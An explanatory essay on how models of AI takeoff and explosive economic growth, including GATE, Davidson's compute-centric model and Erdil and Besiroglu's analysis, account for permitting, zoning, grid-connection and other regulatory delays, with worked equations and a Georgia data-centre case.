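# How Models of AI Takeoff and Explosive Growth Treat Regulatory and Political Delays

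## Takeoff, explosive growth and the approvals that building needs

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the speed at which that happens. Some researchers expect takeoff to spread from computers to the physical economy. Once AI systems and robots can do nearly all the work people now do in mines, in factories and on building sites, machines could build more machines, and output could grow many times faster than today. But building a factory or a power station today requires permission from a local council, an environmental agency and usually a grid operator, and may also require winning a lawsuit. Would permits that take several years matter if AI could run factories that double every year?

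The yearly doubling is an estimate by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview with him, gives his main result as roughly one doubling a year, "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum liked Binder's work but thought it showed only that such growth is possible and gave very little evidence of how likely it is. Permits are one of the things that could keep such growth from happening even if it is possible.

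Doubling time is the time a quantity, such as output or the number of robots, takes to double. For an economy that grows at a rate g each year, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Growth of 2 per cent a year, typical of a rich country, gives a doubling time of 35 years. Explosive growth is about ten times faster, roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 to 2.6 years. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, puts the doubling time of human activity at a quarter of a million years under foraging, about a thousand years under farming and fifteen years under industry.

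Approvals deserve more attention in a fast economy than in a slow one because more growth is possible while a permit is pending. A four-year wait for a permit is a nuisance in an economy that doubles every 35 years, but an economy that could double every year could in principle grow sixteenfold in that time.

### The feedback loops and what they need

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which better AI could produce still better AI. (Forethought is a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

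In the software loop, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. They improve training algorithms, generate training data and find better ways to use trained models. The main delay is training the next model, which takes about three months. The loop needs no new construction because it runs on chips already installed in data centres with power, which is why some argue that software progress can escape the limits on building.

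In the chip technology loop, AI automates research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes chipmaking lithography machines. This allows the same number of factories to produce better chips. Engineers still have to run physical experiments, fit the new technology into existing production lines and then print a stock of new chips, which Forethought expects to take many months. Most of this work happens in existing buildings.

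In the chip production loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the chip factories. A new chip factory takes years to build and needs land, water and a lot of electricity.

An industrial explosion extends the same idea from chips to all physical production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an economy that extracts its own materials, makes parts, assembles robots, builds factories and power plants, and produces the chips that control the robots. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that such an economy could grow much faster than today's because it could manufacture its own workers. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can produce about twice as much. Today a country can reinvest its output in tools and factories but cannot manufacture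 workers, so each extra factory adds less than the one before. Robot workers would remove that limit because they can be built along with the factories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think human labour is the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth, and that once automation removes it, output could double every few years or even every few months. But almost everything on their list of what the machines would build currently requires a permit, so permission could become the next bottleneck.

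Forethought gives rough odds that each loop, taken alone, would speed up over time instead of fizzling out: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The production loop gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, but it is also the loop most exposed to permits. The odds hold "absent human bottlenecks like regulation". Forethought says the true likelihood is lower but does not estimate by how much.

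How much approvals could delay takeoff itself depends on which feedback loop drives it. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. People who expect a faster takeoff think better algorithms would take AI far past human level within three to twelve months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. On that view, permits can delay what very capable AI does in the physical world, but probably not its arrival. People who expect a slower takeoff think it would depend mostly on chip factories and robots, over five to twenty years, in which case construction delays would also delay takeoff.

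Forethought also considers a scenario in which a large software explosion comes first and improves technology so much that the lags in the other two loops shrink. Better technology could plausibly shorten the time it takes to pour concrete and install machinery, but it's less clear that it would shorten a public hearing.

### One project, from site to operation

A company that doesn't want to wait for the grid might build a data centre in the United States with its own gas-fired power plant. It starts by looking for land near a gas pipeline and a high-voltage line. It often buys an option on the land instead of the land itself, since the project may still fail.

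Local governments set zoning rules, which determine what can be built on a piece of land. If the site is farmland, the county or city usually has to rezone it or grant a special permit, typically after a public hearing and a vote by elected officials. Neighbours have more direct influence over this decision than over the other approvals.

Environmental review of a private project like this one consists largely of an air permit, which the Clean Air Act requires before construction under a programme called New Source Review. State and local agencies issue most of these permits, under minimum requirements set by the Act and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. If the project uses federal land or needs certain federal permits, a federal agency may also have to study its effects under the National Environmental Policy Act.

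How hard the permit is to get depends on whether the plant is a "major" or a "minor" source of pollution, which is judged by what its equipment could emit, even if it actually emits less. A developer whose turbines would exceed the threshold can avoid the major-source process by accepting an enforceable cap that keeps their emissions below it. Lawyers call such a plant a "synthetic minor source" (Gibson Dunn, *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*). Amanda Garcia, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, objects in Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026) that many "minor" sources are large industrial facilities. In July 2026 EPA proposed to drop the federal requirement for public notice and comment on minor permits, though states could keep their own.

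Meanwhile the company applies for a grid connection, since on-site gas is often a stopgap. It joins the interconnection queue, the list of power plants and large electricity users waiting for permission to connect. The utility or regional grid operator then studies whether the network can carry the load and what upgrades it would need. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to defend or revise their rules for large users. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that the operators replied with six different sets of proposals and that states still make siting decisions. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wants to study large users and new power plants in a single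 review.

The company could also avoid the queue by staying off the public grid for good. Its generators would then be exempt from the Acid Rain Program, one part of the Clean Air Act, according to guidance EPA (2026) issued in July.

Opponents can challenge the permits in court or before another regulator. A judge may halt work or send a permit back to the agency, but the company can often keep building at its own risk while the case is pending. National governments sometimes take sides. The law firm Clark Hill reports, in an article on data-centre turbines, that the US Justice Department may intervene in a federal suit in Mississippi to support the government's policy on AI dominance.

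*Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (Rives, 2026) describes a data centre project in Covington, Georgia, that went through several of these steps out of order. The developer, ServerFarm, planned 37 diesel backup generators, and another company, VoltaGrid, was to supply 33 gas generators until the data centre could connect to the grid. The state posted a public notice in November 2025, which led a small local nonprofit, Sustainable Newton, to start watching the site. Its president took photographs in June, and later aerial pictures showed that ServerFarm had installed 36 of the diesel generators and VoltaGrid had begun installing the gas ones before either company had an air permit. In July the state ordered VoltaGrid to stop work.

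Local groups then argued that all the generators serve one facility and belong under a single major permit, and that VoltaGrid also needs approval from the state's utility regulator. VoltaGrid disputes the regulator's authority over it, and the regulator set a hearing for December. At the end of August, the company was still waiting for its air permit. This is one messy case, but the physical work had clearly moved ahead of the approvals.

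Many of the steps can overlap:

| Step | Who decides | What must come first | What can run in parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site choice | Developer and landowner | Nothing | Early talks with the utility |
| Zoning | County or city | A site | Air permit, grid study, equipment orders |
| Air permit | Usually a state or local agency | A site and a list of equipment | Zoning, grid study |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | A site and an expected load | Zoning, air permit, construction |
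| Construction | Developer | Zoning and, for most work, the air permit | Grid upgrades |
| Lawsuit | Court or utility regulator | Usually a decision to challenge | Construction, unless someone orders a halt |
| Operation | Developer, within the permits | Finished equipment and a power supply | A pending grid connection, if on-site power suffices |

Because steps overlap, the total wait is the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on each other, not the sum of every permit's time. Governments can also let more steps run in parallel without abolishing any of them. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* describes an EPA proposal of May 2026 that would let developers put up building shells and certain foundations while the air permit is pending, so part of the wait for the permit would overlap with construction.

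### Lags, limits and vetoes

Construction lag is the time from breaking ground, or committing materials, to the start of production. It would exist even without a government. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives the example of robots, whose output currently doubles about every three years on average and cannot rise much above trend until new factories open. Faster machines and better designs could shorten this lag directly.

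Building also faces three kinds of political constraint. Approval lag is the time from first application to legal permission to build or connect, including delays from lawsuits. A throughput limit is the most capacity the authorities can approve in a year, however early the applications arrive. A veto is a refusal, ban or moratorium that stops a project instead of delaying it.

How much an approval delay slows growth depends on whether a company can apply for new plants before its previous ones are running. Suppose a company wants to start one plant this year, two next year, four the year after and eight the year after that, and every approval takes three years. If it can apply today for the eight plants it will want in three years, the delay barely slows its growth after the initial wait. But applying that early requires sites, money and a settled design for far more plants than it now runs,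 and settling a design is hard when technology is changing quickly. If the company can apply only once the previous plants are running, the delay adds three years to every generation of plants, and annual doubling is impossible.

If the agency has staff to approve only four plants a year, applying early no longer helps. The number of plants rises by at most four each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. More staff, or AI that reviews applications, would raise the limit, but approvals would have to double every year to sustain annual doubling in the number of plants.

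The effect of a veto depends on whether the company can go elsewhere. Forethought expects countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to play a larger part in an explosion that relies on factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states more willing to ignore environmental rules would grow faster and gain power over democracies. If they're right, a ban in one country may mainly shift growth to other countries.

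In practice, delays and refusals are hard to separate. If a developer is refused in one county and starts again in the next, the project is only delayed. A delay can also stop a project altogether if it outlasts the developer's financing.

### Four ways to treat approvals in a forecast

An analysis of takeoff or explosive growth can treat these constraints in four ways, each shown here with an invented example.

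- An explicit parameter: a modeller allows one year to build each generation of factories and two years to approve it, then reports how growth changes when approval takes four.
- Absorbed in measured data: an economist takes the average time from announcement to opening for past car plants and uses it as the time a robot factory needs to copy itself, with permits somewhere inside the average.
- A verbal caveat: a researcher calculates that output could double every year and adds that regulation might slow this down, but leaves the calculation as it was.
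- An assumed waiver: a novelist of the near future has the president open a desert to robot-run factories in March, and the robots break ground in April.

A scenario can also assume a waiver without saying so, by having factories built with no mention of permits. The quickest way to tell the treatments apart is to ask how the forecast would change if permits took twice as long. A model with an explicit delay parameter would give a new forecast, whereas a verbal caveat leaves the number unchanged and readers have to discount it themselves, as they do with Forethought's odds on the three loops.

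Delays absorbed into historical averages are the hardest to judge. An average drawn from past projects includes time spent waiting for approval, so a model that uses it accounts for some regulatory delay. But that waiting time reflects the places and years in the data, and how much was being built there. The average also leaves out projects that a veto stopped, because they never opened. The estimate may be too pessimistic if governments speed up approvals for AI, and too optimistic if an agency that handled ten applications a year receives a thousand.

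## Regulation in economic growth theory

The expectation of explosive growth rests largely on a standard equation in growth economics. It gives a country's output Y in terms of its labour L, its capital K (machines, buildings and other equipment) and its productivity A, which covers technology and anything else that makes workers and machines more effective:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital. If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 23 per cent, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. The next doubling takes twice as many new machines and again adds 23 per cent, so growth from investment alone fades. If a country could buy AI workers like machines, this limit would disappear, because L and K would double together and output would double too.

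Growth would accelerate if some of the AI workers did research, because new ideas raise productivity, A. But ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that in the United States, research effort has to grow by about 3 per cent for productivity to grow by 1 per cent, a return of 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth still accelerates as long as this return and the returns to scale on labour and capital add up to more than 1. With a return of 0.32, the returns to scale have to exceed 0.68, where 1 would mean that doubling both inputs doubles output.

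Even without new ideas, growth could reach 30 per cent a year if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a system using as much computation as a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker replaced. At that price, a country would need to invest 20 per cent of its income to grow that fast, an ordinary rate of investment. If the brain uses ten times as much computation, as some estimates suggest, the country would have to invest everything it produced. Chips are getting cheaper, reducing the investment needed, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

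### Where a rule would enter the equation

Nothing in this equation stands for a permit, but there are several places to put one.

A law could bar AI from certain tasks, such as deciding court cases or treating patients unsupervised. People would have to keep doing those tasks, so AI could expand only part of the labour in the equation.

Rules could also hold back investment. In the version of Erdil and Besiroglu's model that leaves out new ideas, growth is proportional to the share of income that becomes new machines and AI workers. If regulators allow only half of a country's savings to be invested in factories and data centres, growth halves. If rules instead double the cost of each AI worker, growth falls by 38 per cent.

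A rule could also lower productivity, for example by making every plant 10 per cent less efficient. In today's economy, that would leave a country about 10 per cent poorer than without the rule, and growth would eventually return to its old rate. In an economy that manufactures its own workers, lower output also means fewer new workers the next year, so the growth rate falls by a tenth, say from 30 to 27 per cent. After twenty years, the economy would be 44 per cent smaller than without the rule, including the immediate 10 per cent loss. A modest regulatory burden therefore matters more in these models than in ordinary ones, at least if it applies everywhere.

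### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and rate how likely each one is to block it.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments restrict the training or use of AI | 10–33% | The incentives to use AI are enormous, and training keeps getting cheaper |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | 10–33% | Built-up land covers about 1.5% of habitable land, and energy use could grow a thousandfold |
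| Automation spreads slowly | 10–33% | Thirty to forty years looks like the slowest plausible pace, and the last tasks to go add the most output |
| AI systems are hard to control | 10–33% | This would have to leave something like a quarter of all tasks to people |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past revisions of GDP show little consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers could produce fast growth without it |
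| People prefer human providers | 1–10% | The preference probably covers only 5–10% of tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits production | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from those limits |

If the objections were independent, and we took 20 and 5 per cent as rough midpoints for the two ratings, the chance that none of them held would be only about 27 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu put explosive growth this century at about as likely as not, given AI that can do most or all tasks. They think the objections tend to be correlated, because very capable AI would help people get around many bottlenecks at once. Regulation is one of the bottlenecks for which this is least obvious, since more intelligent AI wouldn't automatically make people more willing to consent.

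Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, lists regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth. The argument is partly that training a leading model takes so many chips that a government would easily notice the data centre. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu adds that only one company makes the crucial lithography machines. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from some kinds of work, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers run short of data. A visible failure of an AI system might scare governments into doing so.

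Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restrictions would hold worldwide for decades. They argue that enforcement would require more and more surveillance as algorithms improve, citing two estimates from computer vision that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 or 16 months. They also think AI's economic and military value would make controls on it resemble nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation, more than the regulation of nuclear power. Besiroglu considers nuclear power a weak precedent because only about 5 per cent of the world's income goes to energy, while 65 to 70 per cent goes to labour.

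One historical example is Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop textile machines and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out, and the authorities overlooked the tools for building the machines.

Most of these replies are about rules on AI and apply poorly to construction permits. Cheaper training, for example, doesn't shorten the wait for a power line. Britain was trying to keep its machines from foreigners, not to delay factories at home. The argument from incentives does apply, since a country that could grow much faster would lose more by waiting, but we can't infer from it how quickly a planning board would respond.

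For this rating, regulation also counts as blocking explosive growth only if it keeps growth near historical rates for several decades, so shorter delays don't count. Besiroglu expects regulation to cause a delay "on the order of multiple years", which he doesn't consider large relative to the wait for such AI, though someone planning for the 2030s might.

The section on regulation contains no equations, and the rating is a judgement. Erdil and Besiroglu connect regulation to their model of partial automation only in their closing discussion, where they say that output could still rise enormously even if rules kept AI out of large parts of the economy.

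### The delay they did model

Erdil and Besiroglu do put numbers on a different delay, the time between paying for new equipment and having it in use. In an appendix, they let spending feed into the capital stock gradually instead of at once. If growth without any delay would be g₀, and the typical delay is T years, actual growth is:

g = (√(1 + 4g₀T) − 1) / 2T

In Erdil and Besiroglu's worked case, the delay T equals 1/g₀, where g₀ is the growth rate without the delay. This cuts growth to about 62 per cent of g₀. An economy on course to grow by 30 per cent a year would grow by 18.5 per cent instead, with a delay of 3.3 years. They say this effect is safe to ignore because their uncertainty about costs and saving is much larger. That's reasonable if the question is whether growth would be far above today's, but the same delay would push an economy that only just met their 30 per cent threshold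 well below it.

The faster an economy could grow, the shorter the delay needed to cause the same proportional cut. In an economy that could double every year, as in Binder's estimate, a delay of less than a year and a half is enough.

The appendix doesn't mention permits, though T could include them. The model's gradual delay would describe permitting poorly, because some of the investment starts producing almost immediately. That fits a company adding machines to an existing building better than one that can't start construction until an agency gives approval.

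### Davidson and the critics

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had already discussed many of the same issues. Davidson acknowledges that the growth models ignore many bottlenecks, including regulation of AI, the transport of materials, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. He replies that the incentives to remove them would be huge and that one willing country would be enough. He also points out that large economies have grown by 10 per cent a year, and that people already manage companies that grow by 30 per cent.

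Davidson gives less than a 50 per cent chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 per cent growth, but says he had spent very little time on the question. He puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 per cent, which allows for the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI doesn't arrive in time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this estimate as though it assumed such AI. Like them, he treats regulation as a reason to lower a probability, and his growth models do not include it.

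Samuel Hammond criticises both reports in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent a year. He objects partly on mathematical grounds, because the models are very sensitive to returns to scale and nobody knows whether today's estimates would hold in such a different economy. Erdil and Besiroglu's margin between 0.68 and 1 is a partial answer, but it depends on the return to research staying near 0.32, and Hammond expects this return to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.

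Hammond's point about institutions is more relevant to permits. People who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close 40 per cent or more of the wage gap with Americans. Hammond takes this as a sign that a country's wealth depends more on its technology and institutions than on how much labour and capital it accumulates. Institutions are part of A in the equation, and adding AI workers doesn't automatically improve them. He thinks anyone who expects growth to break through regulation is "implicitly forecasting massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change". In other words, he accuses them of assuming that the rules will be waived. His claim seems too strong in general, since a government can hire more permit staff without violating anyone's property rights. But it's hard to see how hiring alone would let construction double every year.

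In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado examines individual industries instead of using equations. He argues that land-use policy, which is decided through local politics, is the main driver of housing costs in big cities. Solar farms, mines and transmission lines face years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In medicine, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Computers and the internet didn't remove these obstacles, and Dourado sees no reason why AI would. He expects AI to transform media, which doesn't require environmental impact statements, but estimates that media makes up perhaps 2 per cent of world output.

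Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) is more hopeful about health and says it is at least possible that AI tools will speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. Drugs discovered sooner would still have to go through the trials Dourado criticizes.

Dourado identified places where cheap labour wouldn't help much, but his argument doesn't refute the growth models, because he was writing in 2023 about AI as a better software tool, not about robots that can build factories. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Heretical thoughts on AI* replied that local opposition and excessive regulation "probably won't matter much if GDP is growing by 20% or 30%". But growth would have to reach 20 per cent first, and Dourado doubts that it can under existing rules.

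### When one essential task stays slow

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones express Dourado's worry in a mathematical model. In it, output requires many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. When AI makes most tasks cheap, spending shifts to those that remain expensive, and the growth of the whole economy comes to depend on how fast those tasks improve. Hammond quotes Charles Jones's summary that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In later work, Jones calls such tasks weak links.

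Automation can produce a very large one-time gain even when the remaining tasks limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI took over 90 per cent of tasks and made them almost free, output could rise a hundredfold. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that tasks replace one another rather poorly. A hundredfold increase over ten years is growth of 58 per cent a year.

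That hundredfold increase assumes that the workers and resources automation frees move into the remaining tasks. If none of them could move, the same formula would give a tenfold increase, or 26 per cent a year over ten years. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for approvals, because a county still has only one planning board even when automation frees many workers.

A small invented example shows what happens if approval is the weak link. Suppose approval makes up 5 per cent of the tasks in the economy, nobody can move into it, and the elasticity is again 0.5. If x is the amount of everything else and a is the amount of approval, both starting at 1, output is:

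Y = 1 / (0.95/x + 0.05/a)

Let x double every year while the authorities approve no more than before.

| Year | Everything else | Output | Growth that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.9 | 70% |
| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 37% |
| 7 | 128 | 17.4 | 13% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.6 | 2% |

Growth stays above 30 per cent a year for five years and has nearly stopped by year ten, because output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. Doubling the amount of approval would raise that limit to 40 times. If approvals grew by 5 per cent a year, output would eventually grow at the same rate, however fast the factories multiplied. Davidson is therefore right that a bottleneck doesn't rule out a large temporary boost, and Aghion and his co-authors are also right that automating 95 per cent of tasks needn't change growth permanently.

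### Is a permit really an input?

A company typically needs approval to build a plant, which can then run for decades, subject to renewals and inspections. The example instead treats approval as an input that a factory needs every day it runs, like steel or electricity. Setting a to zero in the equation would therefore eliminate all output, whereas existing factories would keep producing if an agency stopped issuing building permits.

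So construction approval belongs in the part of the model that describes investment. If the authorities approve a fixed number of identical plants each year, the economy then keeps growing, but ever more slowly, instead of hitting a ceiling of 20. The same happened with the agency that could approve only four plants a year.

A permit also does not correspond to a fixed amount of output. If better technology makes each new plant ten times as productive, the same number of permits allows ten times as much new production. Companies could also build larger plants, though these often face stricter review, as major sources do compared with minor sources under the Clean Air Act. They can also redesign a project to need fewer approvals, or put new machines in old buildings.

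Waiting also differs from ordinary work because many projects can wait at the same time if the agency has enough staff. The weak-link equation therefore describes a throughput limit better than an approval lag. It fits best where the law requires a person for every unit of work, such as a doctor to check each diagnosis an AI makes. Such a law limits which tasks AI may do, and applying early for approval does not remove that limit.

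The biggest difference is in how supply responds to scarcity. In a market, whoever supplies the scarce input gets rich, and others rush to supply more of it. In the example, approval would earn 98 per cent of all income by year ten if companies could buy it at a market price. A planning board can't legally auction its votes, so it doesn't have the usual financial incentive to approve more. Companies would still want approval, and could seek it through lobbying, payments to the surrounding community or a new law. Davidson's argument that people would have huge incentives to remove bottlenecks is strongest here, because each additional approval becomes more valuable as everything else becomes cheap.

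But residents could use that pressure to demand more money, or they could refuse to sell at any price, and the equations are compatible with both. In growth models, the outcome depends heavily on whether agencies can handle more applications as more arrive, and on whether a law restricts new plants or everyday tasks. The models have no term for what a legislature will do when a permit is worth a fortune. Erdil and Besiroglu list as open questions how a technology's value affects the delays that regulation causes, and whether governments have often blocked, for decades, innovations that could multiply output tenfold. Few, if any, past innovations had that potential, so there is little history to check.

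## Simulations of AI takeoff and the delays they contain

A takeoff simulation starts from today's economy and calculates the following years one at a time. It needs assumptions about how fast spending on chips can rise and how quickly that spending turns into working computers. Permit delays could affect either number. GATE, a model by Epoch AI, treats construction in the most detail. It has parameters for how costly it is to build quickly, but none for permits, zoning, grid approval or opposition.

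### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020.

Davidson measures AI progress in effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore doubles the effective compute the same chips provide. In his simulation, increasing effective compute produces AI that can automate more tasks. Automation then raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and part of the extra output pays for a bigger training run.

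*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the online guide to the simulation, gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could fully automate cognitive work. The median takeoff lasts 3.6 years if such AI arrives before 2100. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says takeoff would last about three years and significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

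These figures describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. If hospitals took ten years to adopt an AI doctor, Davidson's takeoff could end before they began using it. Slow adoption would lengthen the takeoff only indirectly, by reducing output and therefore the money available for chips and research.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can enter their own parameters. Its diagram has boxes for investment, capital, labour, effective compute, production and research, but none for permission to build. The closest substitute is to make spending on chips grow more slowly. This is a crude way to represent a permit delay, because a company waiting for a permit often has plenty of money but nowhere to run its chips.

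### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has a similar loop. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more computing power. Ege Erdil, who started the project, and Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated it, had reviewed the objections to explosive growth two years earlier.

In the simulation, a single planner sets consumption and investment for the whole world to make an average household as well off as possible over the long run. By default, the simulation begins in 2025, with a world economy of $110 trillion and AI hardware spending of $200 billion a year. Full automation requires a training run about 60 billion times larger than the largest one at the start, counting better algorithms as well as more chips.

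In GATE, growth accelerates as computers take over more tasks, and tends to level off once they can do them all. Epoch AI says GATE's predictions are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts" and are only as good as the assumptions a user chooses. It considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers.

GATE slows construction through an adjustment cost, an extra charge for building quickly. Suppose a company adds hardware at a yearly rate x, measured as a share of what already exists. Rearranging GATE's equation gives the cost as a multiple of the normal price:

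M = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

The timescale a (2 years by default) describes how quickly investment can become working hardware, and χ (4 by default) sets how steeply costs rise. If x is 1, the hardware costs (3^4 − 1) / 8 = 10 times the normal price. At that rate the world's stock of AI hardware would double about once a year, after allowing for the 30 per cent that fails or becomes obsolete.

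A user who thinks politics will slow construction could raise the timescale to 4 years, the top of Epoch AI's range. Doubling the stock every year would then cost 39 times the normal price. If spending stayed at ten times the normal price of that hardware, the stock would double about every two years instead of every year.

That is the effect of one equation alone. In the full simulation, the planner would also change how much to invest and how to divide the investment between hardware and research, so takeoff needn't take twice as long. Anyone who tries this on GATE's public website should test nearby values too, because Epoch AI warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan and gives unreliable results.

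### Where the two years come from

Epoch AI bases the two-year default on John VerWey's study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region.

This is a construction lag. It would include delays from a lawsuit that stopped work halfway through, or from a permit that held up the opening of a finished factory. But it leaves out any time spent waiting for approval before construction began and, like other averages of finished projects, any factory that a veto stopped.

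Epoch AI may have compensated for some of this by making costs rise so steeply, but the reason it gives is the complicated supply chain for chips, which depends on specialized lithography machines, packaging and chemicals. Housing developments don't need those machines, but they can compete with data centres for land and grid connections, and their residents can object to a new data centre.

Adjustment costs are much milder for the rest of the economy's capital, such as ordinary factories and machines. The default timescale is one year, and costs rise much less steeply. Doubling this capital every year would cost only 38 per cent more than the normal price, or 76 per cent more with a timescale of two years. (The paper says that investing an amount equal to the whole existing stock in a year would lose about 70 per cent to adjustment costs, but its formula gives 27 per cent.)

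For ordinary capital, Epoch AI relies partly on estimates from the British economy between 1970 and 2000. British companies needed planning permission in those years, so the estimates may include some of the resulting delay. But British industry was not trying to double every year, and there is little reason to think that a planning system under that much pressure would cost only 38 per cent more.

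GATE has other settings that could represent political limits. One is a fixed factor of production, such as land, which could stand for a shortage of sites where communities allow construction. Epoch AI leaves it off by default. At its highest setting, doubling labour and other capital would raise output by 62 per cent instead of 100 per cent.

Users can also cap the size of training runs or tax hardware purchases. The cap prohibits developers from doing larger training runs but doesn't stop them from building data centres. The tax makes building more expensive without delaying it.

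The paper's discussion of regulation is about rules that would keep AI out of certain jobs, such as lawyer and judge. Epoch AI says future versions may include these rules. The paper also lists electricity supply among the constraints "not fully captured by our existing adjustment-cost specification", but it doesn't mention local consent.

### Why a rising cost is different from a wait

In GATE, the planner can always build faster by spending enough money. It can double the world's AI hardware this year by paying ten times the normal price, or triple it by paying more. If a permit took two years regardless of what the applicant offered, the planner could get no new data centres this year.

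Replacing GATE's adjustment cost with a fixed wait would slow the first two years of the simulation but could speed up the rest. Unless the user switches on an option for uncertainty, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold, so it could apply early and pay no extra charge.

GATE's cost also depends only on percentage growth, so going from one data centre to two in a year carries the same premium as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This makes some sense for chip factories, since a bigger industry has more suppliers and more experienced builders, but less for a throughput limit, which gets tighter as the economy grows.

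A veto fits the equation even less well, because a county that has banned data centres will not approve one at any price. GATE also has nobody who could impose such a ban, since the planner decides for everyone.

The adjustment cost describes some political obstacles quite well. A developer who doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can buy gas turbines, and one who faces opposition can choose a more expensive site or pay the community more. In these cases companies are buying speed, so a steep cost curve seems a fair approximation, but it stops being one when there is nothing left to buy that would shorten the delay.

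### The AI Futures Project's model

*AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces a simulation that forecasts when AI will reach certain ability milestones and how fast takeoff will be between them. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The milestones include an automated coder, which would fully automate coding, and superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

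In this simulation, AI helps with AI research, which brings the next improvement sooner. The simulation puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point.

Both milestones are defined by what AI is able to do, as in Davidson's model, so superintelligence would count as having arrived even if its first factory had not yet been approved. Slow permits could still postpone the milestones if they left AI companies short of computing power, but delays to robots or steelworks wouldn't directly postpone them.

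Rules on how companies use AI internally would have a more direct effect. If a government required people to approve every experiment that an AI system proposed, the AI would be just as capable but would speed up research less, creating a lag between ability and use inside the companies that build AI. The revision of three to five years suggests that the forecast is quite sensitive to how much AI speeds up research.

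The group's online version has five main sliders for the parameters that most affect its results for both takeoff and arrival dates. Users can switch some features off.

### Cunningham and colleagues' feedback model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without adding human researchers or computing power. Their model centers on a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find still better algorithms. The loop sustains acceleration only if each round of improvement causes a proportionally larger one.

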